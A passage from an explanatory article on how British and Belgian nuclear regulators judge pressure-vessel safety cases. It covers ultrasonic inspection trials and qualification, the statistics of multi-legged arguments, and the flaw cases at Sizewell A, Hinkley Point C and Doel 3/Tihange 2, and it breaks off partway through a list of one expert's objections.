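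Detection also depended on the angle of the sound beam. Probes set at 70 degrees contributed most to finding cracks near the surface, which conventional 45- and 60-degree probes often missed. Using only the 45- and 70-degree probes worked about as well as a much longer procedure. Adding more probes might have improved detection by a few per cent, but would also have led teams to reject good steel.

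A few teams got almost perfect results with special procedures that combined standard and advanced techniques. This was important evidence that ultrasound could meet the needs of a vessel's safety case. Most of these teams had highly qualified scientists and spent several weeks handling the data, which would be difficult during a normal reactor shutdown. But one team that routinely inspected reactors scanned a nozzle assembly in less than an hour and still got good results.

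Measuring cracks was harder than finding them. The special procedures rejected every dangerous defect only when the analysts added 3 to 6 mm to the reported sizes. This correction was not enough for the code procedures, because teams using them missed some dangerous cracks entirely. ONR expects an owner's calculations to allow for errors in measuring cracks. In the worked example, an allowance of 6 mm would increase the largest crack that might remain from 23 mm to 29 mm and reduce the margin from 2.8 to 2.2.

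Teams were most likely to underestimate the most dangerous cracks, which were smooth, sharp-edged, at least 25 mm deep and near the vessel's stainless steel lining. The wall there receives the most neutrons and is the first part chilled by emergency cooling water. Smooth, sharp cracks were also the hardest to detect. Inspectors normally set up their equipment on blocks containing simple artificial reflectors, and Crutzen points out that success on these is little evidence that a procedure will find a fatigue crack.

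Crutzen also found human reasons for errors. Some advanced techniques relied too much on their inventors or on exceptionally skilled operators. Some teams had so little experience with real cracks that they did not believe their own instrument readings.

The PISC II results are strongest as a comparison between procedures, and they show that two inspections with the same general name can differ greatly in what they find. They do not measure how well inspectors perform at a working reactor. Nearly all the tests took place in laboratories, and many teams scanned by hand, whereas machines usually do the scanning at reactors. Most of the defects were artificial, although the artificial smooth cracks gave echoes similar to those from real fatigue cracks.

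In a project called NESC-1, inspectors examined a large steel cylinder without knowing what defects it contained. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they generally did better than the teams in comparable PISC II trials a decade earlier.

### How the trials changed British practice

The owner of Sizewell B planned to rely on ultrasound to show that its vessel and other critical components had no dangerous cracks. According to *Validation of Sizewell "B" ultrasonic inspections*, a paper from the British company AEA Technology, evidence from various trials indicated that ultrasound could do this, but that its performance depended heavily on how people applied it. It would not be enough for the owner to say that it had inspected a weld with ultrasound, or even that it had followed a code.

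The owner therefore had to test the particular inspections it would use. *Validation results of the pre-service ultrasonic inspections of the Sizewell B pressurizer*, another AEA Technology paper, says this meant validating both the procedures and the key operators. *New NDE centre to validate Sizewell B PWR inspection* (1984) announced an independent Inspection Validation Centre at Risley in north-west England, where operators would examine test pieces with deliberate flaws under realistic conditions.

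The announcement appeared in November 1984, only two months after the last PISC II plates went back to the organisers, so PISC II cannot have prompted the decision. Earlier trials, including PISC I, had already raised the doubts. PISC II later gave better evidence that the doubts were justified and that good procedures could overcome them.

The British practice spread through a common European method, which a working group in the third round of PISC began drafting and the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published in 1995. ONR traces this method to the validation work for Sizewell B and considers it the only available scheme well suited to inspections that a safety case relies on to find particular defects.

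### How an inspection qualifies

Inspection qualification means proving that an inspection can find what the safety case needs it to find. The fifth edition of ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) covers the equipment, the written procedure and the people who use them.

The owner begins with an inspection specification, which describes the component, the access to it, and the type, size, position and angle of the defects inspectors must find. The sizes usually come from design codes or from specialists in metals and fracture. In the worked example, the specification might require inspectors to detect and reject any crack at least 20 mm deep near a particular weld. Without this information, nobody could say what would count as success. ENIQ states that no qualification is possible when an owner cannot specify the type and position of the defects.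 The speculative inspections ONR wants may therefore be valuable, but they cannot be qualified in this way because they look for unexpected damage.

The designers of the inspection then write a technical justification, which gives the evidence that it should work. They might explain why sound from a certain probe will reflect from the face of the crack, and support this with computer models, laboratory results and experience at other plants. They also identify the essential parameters, the details that could significantly affect the result, such as the angle of the probe. The procedure has to keep these within set limits.

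The technical justification is necessary because practical trials cannot cover every possible crack. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that an inspection finds at least 95% of cracks of a certain type, inspectors would have to find 59 out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If they missed one, they would need more cracks. Realistic test pieces are expensive and slow to make, and an owner might need to repeat the trials for several types of crack. ENIQ therefore uses a smaller number of difficult cases and relies on the technical justification to show why success with these implies success with the rest.

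ENIQ prefers to test the procedure in open trials, in which the operators may know where the defects are. These trials are still demanding, because the operators have to explain their results in full detail to the assessors. If a crack gives a weaker echo than the designers predicted, the team has to explain why, and may discover a fault in the procedure.

Blind trials mainly test the operators. They examine a test piece without knowing what defects it contains, and some areas have none, so an operator who reports cracks everywhere will fail. An invigilator watches throughout. The organisers hide the identification marks on the test pieces, lock away the drawings and stop anyone from taking data off the site. If they want to reuse the pieces, they do not tell the operators afterwards where the cracks were. ONR considers blind trials a strong part of qualifying operators for the most important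 inspections, and does not consider the ordinary international certificate for inspectors sufficient.

ENIQ recommends testing the procedure separately from the operators who use it. If an operator failed a blind trial with an untested procedure, nobody would know whether the operator or the procedure had caused the failure.

A qualification body assesses the evidence, runs the trials and issues the certificates. It may be an independent company, a separate part of the owner's organisation or a panel formed for one job. ONR prefers an independent company, and insists that the body can judge without outside pressure. Independence matters because an owner with a finished component and a delayed project has an interest in a favourable result.

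The method leaves much to the body's judgement. *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology for Qualification* points out that the method is qualitative and gives no explicit guidance on how to weigh the technical justification against the trial results. A certificate therefore does not state the probability that the inspection will find a given crack. The owner calculates the defect size margin using the "size that inspection reliably finds", which rests partly on expert opinion.

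An inspection may also fail to meet its specification. ENIQ then allows the parties to agree on an easier requirement or record the limitation on the certificate. Either may be reasonable, but the owner has to redo the fracture calculation. If the inspection in the worked example could reliably find only cracks at least 25 mm deep, the margin would fall from 2.8 to 2.3.

### The steam generator welds at Hinkley Point C

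The manufacturer of the steam generators for Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, had this problem when the fracture calculation changed, even though the inspection had met its specification.

The weld joins the domed lower end of the steam generator to the thick plate that holds its tubes. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023) explains that heat treatment after welding had left a high residual stress. The inspection had already been qualified to find defects measuring 10 mm by 60 mm, but with the extra stress, that was no longer enough to demonstrate an adequate defect size margin. Framatome, the manufacturer, had to show that inspectors could find defects of 5 mm by 30 mm. It had already completed the original qualification and the end-of-manufacture inspection, so much of the new work was retrospective.

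Framatome developed additional ultrasonic scans and supported them with experiments, computer models and practical trials. An ONR inspector who visited its factory in June 2023 thought there was enough margin for detecting the smaller defects. But the inspector noted that the evidence came from smooth defects, with only a qualitative argument to cover rough ones. PISC II offers some reassurance, because its teams found smooth cracks harder to detect than rough ones. However, planting the rough cracks had altered some of them, so they may not have behaved like natural defects.

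The Inspection Validation Centre, the independent qualification body, had concluded from the written evidence that the inspection should be highly reliable for the smaller defects, but was still analysing the results of a practical trial. Its staff said nobody had pressured them over the schedule or to make technical compromises. ONR expected the trial to confirm the Centre's conclusion and gave the visit a green rating, meaning that no formal action was necessary. It based this rating on the quality of the work, before the full demonstration was complete.

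For the second reactor's steam generators, the manufacturer tried to reduce the stress itself. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) describes a March 2024 inspection of an improved heat treatment, which was based on experience with the first set. Two independent teams had made consistent predictions of the temperatures in the metal. The inspector judged that the treatment would bring the welds closer to what ONR expects of such components, but saw no defect tolerance calculations specific to it. This was good evidence that the welds would be better, but it did not show how large the defect size margin would be.

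### From the test piece to the reactor

A qualified inspection can still miss a crack at a reactor. ENIQ says that qualification alone cannot ensure that operators perform well during the actual inspection. Where relevant, the trials should give operators about as much time as they will have on site, but ENIQ accepts that reproducing site conditions realistically is not always possible or necessary.

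Operators at a reactor may have to wear protective clothing, work in awkward spaces and limit their time there because of radiation. In a blind trial, they know that the test piece probably contains cracks and that an examiner will check their answers. At a reactor, they may examine sound welds for years, which makes it easier to dismiss a faint echo as harmless. ONR warns that inspectors have occasionally failed to report signs of defects even when their procedures seemed suitable.

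Owners therefore need other safeguards. ENIQ suggests audits, repeat inspections, good management and protection from excessive time pressure. It also recommends that operators' certificates expire after a set period, whereas a procedure's certificate can last indefinitely if nothing relevant changes. ONR wants rigorous quality assurance and someone to watch the inspection as it happens. The inspection should also produce records that show the operators followed the procedure.

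For the most important components, ONR asks for more than one inspection of the same metal (redundancy), by different teams where appropriate, and for the inspections to work in different ways (diversity). X-rays, for example, show rounded cavities well but can miss a tight crack that lies across the beam, which ultrasound can detect if the probe is at a suitable angle. Magnetic particles or a penetrating dye can reveal cracks that reach the surface. Two ultrasonic techniques may also be diverse, as the 45- and 70-degree probes in PISC II were.

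Repeating an inspection may not be enough, because the same technique can miss the same cracks each time. Suppose an inspection misses 5% of dangerous cracks. If a second inspection also misses 5%, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, only 0.25% of the cracks will escape both. But suppose 2% of the cracks lie at an angle that the first technique can never detect, and the remaining misses are due to chance. A second team using the same technique will find most of the cracks that the first missed by chance, but none of the badly angled ones, so about 2.1% will still escape. To find the badly angled cracks, the owner needs a technique that approaches them from a different angle or does not depend on the angle.

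## Whether several arguments are better than one

A safety case with four legs is persuasive because it seems unlikely that all four are wrong. This is a good reason for confidence if each leg would fail for a different reason, but four legs may be little better than one if a single mistake could undermine them all. Similarly, a second inspection adds little if it misses the same badly angled cracks as the first.

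As well as examining each leg separately, ONR's inspectors have to look for ways legs could fail together and for factors that affect more than one. Otherwise, an inspector might approve four legs without noticing that they all relied on the same measurement.

### An example with two legs

Suppose a safety case has two arguments for the same claim, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If errors in the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

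Now suppose that both legs rely on the same assumption, such as a value for the toughness of the steel, and that this has a 5% chance of being false. Each leg still has a 10% chance of being unsound, but half of that now comes from the shared assumption. If the assumption is true, each leg has about a 5.3% chance of being unsound for some other reason, since 1 − 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.053. The chance that both are unsound is then:

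0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053²) ≈ 0.053

This is about 5.3%, five times the figure for independent legs. Adding more legs of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of legs | Chance that all are unsound, if independent | Chance that all are unsound, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

Adding more legs that rest on the same assumption cannot bring the chance that all the legs are unsound below 5%, because the assumption itself has a 5% chance of being false. A third leg that did not rest on it, with the same 10% chance of being unsound, would cut that chance from 5.3% to about 0.5%. If new tests instead reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 5% to 1%, the chance that both original legs were unsound would fall to about 1.3%.

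These are chances that the evidence fails to support the claim, not chances that the vessel bursts.

The same problem affects the scores that TAGSI's paper proposed for the strength of each leg. Each point represents a factor of ten, so adding the scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the legs are independent. A total of eight would mean a failure frequency of 10⁻⁸. But if all four legs relied on the same assumption, and it had a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the total should be no more than about four.

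### What the legs of a vessel case share

The evidence that British regulators ask for suggests several weaknesses that the legs of a vessel's safety case could share:

| Shared weakness | Design and manufacture | Failure analysis | Forewarning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steelmaker | The owner cites the steelmaker's good record | Engineers take the toughness from samples of its steel | Surveillance specimens come from the same steel |
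| One stress model | The model shows that the design meets the code | The model determines the largest tolerable crack | That crack size determines what inspectors must find |
| One set of records | Certificates and repair logs show that the work was good | Engineers use the recorded copper content to predict embrittlement | Inspectors use recorded welds and repairs to decide where to look |
| One organisation's optimism | Staff accept a doubtful repair | Staff choose a favourable value for the toughness | Staff dismiss a faint echo as harmless |

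These weaknesses affect the pressure test less, because the water loads the real steel regardless of any errors in the model or the records. But the test is poor evidence about cracks.

An error in the estimated stress could affect two arguments for a structure's safety. If engineers had overlooked the high residual stress in the steam generator weld at Hinkley Point C, both the fracture calculation and the original inspection would have seemed adequate.

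Optimism is probably the hardest of these weaknesses to detect, because each decision may be defensible by itself and no single number is wrong. This is another reason to use third-party inspectors and independent qualification bodies.

### How much a second leg adds

British engineers used multi-legged safety cases for years without a mathematical theory of how the legs combine. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They treat each leg as a set of assumptions and evidence that together support a claim with a certain level of confidence. Their examples concern software, such as the program that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B in an emergency.

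One leg of the argument might rest on testing. If the software responds correctly to 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row, an assessor can be 99% confident that it will fail less than once in every 1,000 real emergencies. This assumes that the simulations are realistic. If there is a 1% chance that they are not, the assessor's doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Running more simulations of the same kind would reduce the original 1% but not the doubt about whether they are realistic.

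In another example, each of two testing legs has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumption is true. One such leg gives 81% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously suppose that two valid legs are worth no more than one, so the most that a second leg can do is raise this to 90%. How close it gets depends on the chance that both assumptions are false:

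- If the chance is 1%, as it would be for independent assumptions, confidence rises to 89.1%.
- If it is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%.
- If it is 10%, the assumptions are always false together, and confidence stays at 81%.

Combining testing with a different kind of second leg, a mathematical proof that the software matched its specification, gave a higher confidence of 98.1%, assuming the same 10% doubts and that the two legs' assumptions were independent. The proof helps so much because it removes all doubt about the claim if the specification is right. No leg of a vessel's safety case can do this, because none is a formal proof.

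Bloomfield and Littlewood thought that the separate arguments, or "legs", used in practice were unlikely to be independent. If engineers discover that one of their assumptions is false, this suggests that they don't understand the system well and should trust their other assumptions less. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cited a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world had checked one another's work for over a century but still overestimated how accurate their results were.

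Engineers can try to design one argument to make up for the known weaknesses of another. The owner of Sizewell B did something like this in the second part of the vessel's safety case, by accepting that the first part might have failed. Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that this is likely to cost more. An argument that assumes less will usually need more evidence to reach the same level of confidence.

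### How a supporting leg can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that two arguments for a claim can together justify less confidence than the better one alone. Safety systems are different in this respect, because if either of two systems can shut down a reactor, the pair is at least as reliable as the better one.

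In one model, an expert considers two kinds of evidence about a piece of safety software. One is testing, which depends on judging correctly whether the software passed each test. The other is verification, which checks that the software matches its specification and depends on that specification being right. The expert's doubts about the two are linked, because a team that has misunderstood what the software should do may make the same mistake in both.

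A second argument often reduces doubt about a claim. In one example, either argument alone left an expert with 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if the arguments were independent would have understated the remaining doubt, at 1.4%.

The final doubt can depend heavily on how the separate doubts are linked. In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The expert's final doubt was 0.02% if the method of judging the tests was right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the method was wrong in all of those cases.

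Littlewood and Wright also found cases where good news made the expert less confident. In one, the expert was 80% confident at the start that the software met its target. A successful verification alone raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful tests alone raised it to 99.96%. But adding the successful verification to the successful tests lowered the expert's confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

This happened because the expert was almost certain beforehand that the specification was right, but thought the software had only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. Verification against a correct specification would almost certainly have exposed any fault, so the expert expected the software to fail. When it passed, either the software had no faults or the specification was wrong and the check was meaningless. The expert's estimated chance that the specification was wrong rose from 0.04% to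 3.7%. If it was wrong, the method of judging the tests was probably wrong too, and the 10,006 successful tests were weak evidence.

Someone reviewing a vessel could reason similarly. Thick welds usually contain a few harmless imperfections. If an ultrasonic inspection finds none, the welds may be exceptionally clean, or the equipment may not be working. Faulty equipment would also cast doubt on any earlier inspection that used it.

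Littlewood and Wright do not say whether real experts would hold beliefs like those in the last example, and they concede that some of the values look unrealistic. The result also depends partly on their pessimistic assumption that any software would pass a check against a wrong specification. They did not find a case in which successful tests lowered the confidence gained from a successful verification. Their work gives inspectors a reason to ask what else could explain a good result, especially a surprisingly good one, but it does not suggest that owners should present fewer argument legs.

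### Turning partial confidence into a figure

An expert who is fairly sure of a strong claim may be tempted to treat a weaker one as certain. Something like this happened with the shutdown software at Sizewell B. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later tests supported the revised figure.

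Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked when this kind of reasoning is justified. Suppose that an expert believes the probability of failure is below y, but has a doubt x about this. In the worst case, the probability is y if the expert is right, and the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most:

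y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The failure probability an expert can claim is never smaller than the expert's doubt about the underlying belief. To claim one failure in 1,000 based on a belief that the rate is at most one in 10,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident in that belief. An expert who was 99.9% confident that a vessel had less than a one in 100 million chance of bursting in a year could claim only about one in 1,000.

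This is far too pessimistic for a system that has already worked, because a system certain to fail would have failed already. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before seeing the system work, the expert can claim only about one failure in 95 demands. After 50 demands without a failure, the expert can claim about one in 1,700 demands.

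By the same method, 40 years of operation without a burst would reduce the vessel's worst-case probability of a burst from 10⁻³ to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This is close to the rate for ordinary pressure vessels, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 0.1% doubt. Even this figure assumes that the vessel will face the same conditions in future years as in past ones, which is doubtful because it is ageing and may never have experienced a sudden injection of cold water.

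### "Possibly perfect" and very reliable

Bishop and colleagues suggest that being confident a system has no faults requires different evidence from being confident it rarely fails. For a very simple system, an expert might conclude from its design and a formal check of its correctness that it may have no faults. For a complicated system, the expert might accept that it has faults but argue that they will seldom cause a failure. Bishop and colleagues think that real experts would be more comfortable with the argument about the simple system.

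Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "possibly perfect" if there is a chance that it will never fail. A system with a 1% chance of being imperfect has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands. By contrast, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first 1,000, and will almost certainly fail within 10,000.

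They used this idea to analyse pairs of systems like the two at Sizewell B, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system depends on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was perfect. The backup has no software and is much simpler.

If engineers know only that two systems are reliable, they cannot multiply their failure probabilities, because an emergency that is difficult for one may also be difficult for the other. If the backup may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail, they can multiply the chance that the main system fails in a given emergency by the chance that the backup is imperfect. The chance that both fail is at most this product, because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which emergency occurs.

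In practice, assessors do not know these two probabilities, and their doubts about them may be linked. For example, the designers of both systems may have worked from the same mistaken requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the chance of a problem common to both:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If C is 10⁻⁵, the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the other two figures to one in 10,000 would reduce the result only to about 10⁻⁵, because C sets a lower limit, as the 5% did in the example with two legs. Littlewood and Rushby note that British nuclear guidance from 2006 recommended against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common problems of this kind.

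A vessel has no backup, so the formula does not apply to it, but the distinction helps clarify what a very low failure rate means. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per year is a chance of six in a million over 60 years. This could mean that every vessel has the same tiny risk, or that about six vessels in a million have a serious flaw and the rest would never burst. Evidence about manufacture and inspection mostly concerns the second possibility, since it is meant to show that a particular vessel is not one of the flawed ones, though a sound vessel may still deteriorate later.

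### Whether anyone can weigh the legs

All these calculations need numbers that nobody has measured. No experiment can show that the chance of a shared assumption being false is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. Bloomfield and Littlewood call choosing such values a "huge difficulty". Littlewood and Wright needed 12 of them for a deliberately simplified case with two legs, and they warn against naively trusting the output of models like theirs. Bishop and colleagues add that experts struggle to state even one or two of their beliefs as probabilities. Claims about vessels are entirely about extremes, which Bishop and colleagues say experts are especially poor at judging.

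In reply, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment must put a figure on confidence. A regulator who approves a vessel has decided that the remaining doubt is small enough, even without saying how small. Bishop and colleagues report that members of an official British study group suggested operators should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", by analogy with ALARP, but that nobody had adopted the idea when their paper appeared.

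Researchers are still working on the methods. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses probability as only one of four ways to examine a safety argument. The others are checking its logic, looking for objections to it and considering the risks that remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new way to calculate confidence.

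ONR relies mainly on engineering judgement, and its inspectors usually discuss likelihood in words rather than numbers. Among other things, they check that no single imperfection could cause gross failure.

An inspector can apply this check to the arguments as well as to the steel, without using probabilities. The inspector supposes that one figure, supplier or document is wrong and sees which arguments still hold. For example, suppose one laboratory measured the steel's toughness and its results were 25% too high. The largest tolerable crack would then be about a third smaller than the engineers had calculated. The fracture analysis might fail, and inspectors might have been looking for cracks that were too large. If little else supported the claim, the inspector could ask for tests at a second laboratory.

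Under British guidance, safety software should undergo "independent confidence-building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier checks both the product and how the supplier made it. If the team finds a weakness, the extra measures should address that weakness. A vessel's owner could similarly ask outside engineers to build their own stress model instead of reviewing the existing one.

Inspectors cannot tell by judgement how much safer a vessel is when the argument for it has five good legs rather than four. They can also check only for shared weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and if they trained in the same field as the designers, they may take the same things for granted.

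## Cases where the evidence was weaker than believed

Since the 1990s, inspectors and regulators have discovered serious mistakes in the evidence for several large nuclear components. The owners assumed the steel was sound because its makers had followed approved methods, but the makers had left cracks or weak metal in it. None of the components burst. These cases are a hard test of the British approach because they show which legs of the argument failed and how well the others supported the claim.

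### The boiler shells at Sizewell A

The boilers at Sizewell A were part of the boundary that held the reactors' hot gas. Each shell was almost 19 metres high and nearly 7 metres across, and the makers had welded it together from seven rings of three curved plates each. Controls on manufacture and a successful pressure test gave the owner reason to think the shells were sound. Cracks were already present during that test, but inspectors found them only in 1996, when they examined some of the welds as part of a periodic safety review.

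ONR explains that the inspectors started with the vertical welds because pressure pulls the wall of a cylinder twice as hard around its circumference as along its length, which makes a crack in a vertical weld more dangerous than one in a horizontal weld. Their other reason was that they suspected reheat cracking, in which metal beside a weld splits during the heat treatment meant to relieve stress in the metal. They found only minor defects in the vertical welds. The extensive cracks were in the horizontal welds of Reactor 2, which they examined next. The longest ran a fifth of the way around the shell, and the deepest went through more than two fifths of the wall.

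Oxide on the cracks, along with tiny cavities between the grains of the metal, linked the cracks to the original heat treatment, so the argument based on manufacture had been wrong from the start. ONR partly blames the choice of steel, an alloy that was stronger than the steel in similar stations but needed particular care in welding. A disproportionate number of failures have occurred in steels of this type. The makers also had a warning when one boiler failed its pressure test, and they reused plates from it to build another.

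In-service inspection found the cracks, but it took thirty years. The shells tolerated the cracks in the meantime, partly because horizontal welds are under lower stress. ONR gives no figure for how close any shell came to breaking, so the shells' survival is weak evidence of a comfortable margin.

The owner machined out the cracks, rewelded the shells and heat-treated them again. The repair could have caused the same kind of cracking, because the metal beside a new weld splits after very little stretching at around 600°C. Engineers therefore controlled the process to limit how much the metal deformed near that temperature. The owner also tested samples of the steel, brought in independent monitors and inspected the shells repeatedly during the work, using several methods. A minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, lists the boilers among the few cases in which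 cracks at nuclear power stations were significant enough to need repair.

### Thousands of flaws at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

The Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2 started up in 1982 and 1983 with pressure vessels of the same design, made in the same way. *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2013), a note from Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), describes failure of the vessel as "not covered by safety studies". The owner, Electrabel, was therefore in much the same position as a British owner that claims incredibility of failure.

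In June 2012, inspectors at Doel 3 were looking for cracks just beneath the vessel's stainless steel lining, because the French plant Tricastin had cracks there. They found none, but their ultrasonic equipment picked up several thousand flaws in the forged steel. In July, a second inspection with probes that could examine the full thickness of the wall showed many more such flaws deeper in. In September, inspectors found similar but fewer flaws at Tihange 2. Electrabel kept both reactors shut.

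Investigators concluded that the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, which are small, flat cracks inside the steel. Steel can hold less hydrogen as it cools, and any excess collects at specks of impurity. The pressure of the gas then cracks the surrounding metal, which the hydrogen has also made more brittle. Forgemasters can prevent this by keeping the hydrogen content low, heating the forging to let the gas escape, and cutting away the part of the ingot where impurities gather. According to ONR, the ingots for the Belgian vessels contained 1.0 to 1.5 parts per million of hydrogen, the makers had cut away less of the impure steel than usual, and nobody could confirm that they had carried out the heat treatment.

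ONR says the original factory inspections were capable of detecting the flakes and the rules required inspectors to report them, but nobody has explained why the flakes are missing from the reports. The factory's magnetic surface tests could not have helped because, as FANC (2013) points out, they find cracks that cut into the surface, not flat ones parallel to it. But ultrasound easily finds flat flaws, so the inspectors either missed thousands of echoes or did not record them.

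The gap in the records also made the flaws harder to explain thirty years later. If the factory had recorded the flaws, Electrabel could have shown that they were old and had not grown. Instead it had to argue from their shape, number and position. An expert group of Belgian professors agreed that the flaws dated from manufacture (NSEG, 2013). FANC thought so too, but conceded that nobody could be certain without cutting up the vessels.

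Other forgings from the same Dutch manufacturer did not have the problem. Electrabel later attributed this partly to the size of the ingots and the combination of sulphur and hydrogen in the steel. Anyone who judged the two vessels by the manufacturer's other forgings would have been wrong.

### The first restart and two surprises

Electrabel told FANC in December 2012 that both reactors were ready to restart immediately. FANC disagreed and set 16 requirements, 11 of which Electrabel had to meet before restarting them. One requirement was a test in which engineers pressurised each vessel and listened for cracking. FANC said the purpose was to reveal any unexpected condition in the vessel, not to validate the calculations.

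By April 2013, Electrabel had met the 11 requirements. Electrabel (2013) stated that the flakes did not affect the integrity of either vessel in any operating or accident condition. FANC allowed the restart in May, and the reactors were running again in June.

The remaining five requirements were due by the next refuelling. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) describes how two of them produced bad news within a year. The first concerned the ultrasonic inspection, which nobody had yet fully qualified for hydrogen flakes. Electrabel tested it on a block from VB395, a steam generator shell that the French manufacturer Areva had rejected because it was full of these flakes. Engineers then cut the block open and measured about 100 of them. In February 2014 they reported that the procedure used in 2012 had underestimated the size of a significant number. A corrected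 and more sensitive procedure measured the flaws in the reactor vessels as larger and found about 60% more of them, bringing the total for the two vessels to about 18,000.

The second surprise came in March 2014, from specimens of VB395 that researchers had irradiated in a test reactor. After a neutron dose equivalent to more than forty years of service, the specimens were far more brittle than the standard formula predicted. To allow for the flakes, Electrabel had added 50°C in 2013 to the predicted temperature at which the steel turned brittle, and FANC had accepted this as cautious. But the evidence for the allowance came mostly from steel that had not yet been irradiated.

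Electrabel shut both reactors again. It had run them for about nine months relying on an inspection that underestimated the size of the flaws and a prediction of embrittlement that its own tests on steel contradicted. FANC had at least asked for the experiments that exposed both problems. It would have been safer if FANC had asked for the results before the restart, especially since British practice is to qualify an inspection before a safety case depends on it.

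The inspection and the embrittlement prediction also both relied on a single rejected forging, because Electrabel had no other steel containing flakes and could not take any from the reactors. The surveillance specimens were made of the vessels' own steel, but they came from places far from the impure zones where flakes form.

### Why FANC let the reactors run again

Electrabel eventually carried out more than 1,500 tests on various steels. The most useful new material was KS02, a flange that a German manufacturer had rejected in 1971 and that also contained hydrogen flakes. It became brittle at the predicted rate, which suggested that the flakes had not caused the extra embrittlement in VB395. Nobody found the cause, but the makers of VB395 had contaminated it with stainless steel left in a ladle and had given it an unusual heat treatment, and either might have contributed. FANC decided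 that VB395 was an outlier, but the new formula for the reactor vessels still included its extra embrittlement as a precaution.

The main argument for the restart was that the flakes lay almost parallel to the surface of the vessel wall. Pressure in a vessel stretches the wall along its surface. This tension opens a crack that cuts into the wall but hardly opens such a flake, much as pulling on the ends of a plywood sheet does little to a gap between its layers.

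Electrabel calculated the largest acceptable size for each flaw, treating flaws that were close together as one. More than 99.75% were less than half that size. Electrabel examined the rest with more detailed computer models, and the worst at Doel 3 was 32% of the acceptable size, a limit that already included a safety factor.

FANC also commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to repeat the calculations with different software. In *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*, the laboratory agreed with Electrabel and found that even fewer flaws needed a closer look. For all but 11 of the 18,000 flaws, the stress intensity at the edge of the flaw was below the lowest toughness the steel could have, even with a safety factor, so those flaws would be harmless however brittle the neutrons had made the vessel. The other 11 would matter only if the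 temperature at which the steel turned brittle were more than 80°C higher than predicted.

This argument was much stronger than the one FANC had accepted in 2013 because it hardly relied on the prediction of embrittlement. The earlier argument depended on that prediction being good, which had been in doubt since the tests on VB395.

Electrabel also had to show that the flakes would not grow. It calculated that repeated loading would enlarge them by at most 3.2% over the life of Doel 3, and less at Tihange 2. When engineers analysed the 2012 and 2014 inspections with the same settings, they saw no growth. However, the reactors had run for less than a year between the inspections, which FANC's technical subsidiary, Bel V, said was too short to count as experimental proof. Bel V also accepted that the flakes had reduced the vessels' safety margin and made failure more likely, though it thought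 the remaining margin was adequate.

In November 2015, FANC authorised both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. It required inspections after the next fuel cycle and at least every three years after that. Both restarted in December. The next inspections found no new flakes, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian reactor vessels show no new inclusions*.

### The critics' case

In early 2015, Professors Walter Bogaerts of Leuven and Digby Macdonald of Berkeley argued that the flakes might grow in service. They suggested that hydrogen from the cooling water could seep through the steel and build up pressure inside the flakes. In its reply, FANC (2015) gave the view of the owner, Electrabel, that too little hydrogen would enter the steel and that the stresses pulling the flakes open were too low. FANC had reconvened the group of Belgian professors to examine the theory, and the group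 consulted three outside specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. The specialists were not convinced by the theory either. The group did ask Electrabel for better calculations of the pressure in the flakes during an emergency cooldown, and Electrabel supplied them.

A more detailed objection came from inside the review. FANC had asked nine international experts whether Electrabel's new estimates of toughness were sound. Eight had no major concerns, chiefly because the calculated loads on the flakes were so low. The ninth disagreed, and FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) includes a list of that expert's reasons. Among them were these:

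- The steel around dense clusters of flakes might be less tough than the samples, because the clusters probably mark the most impure metal.
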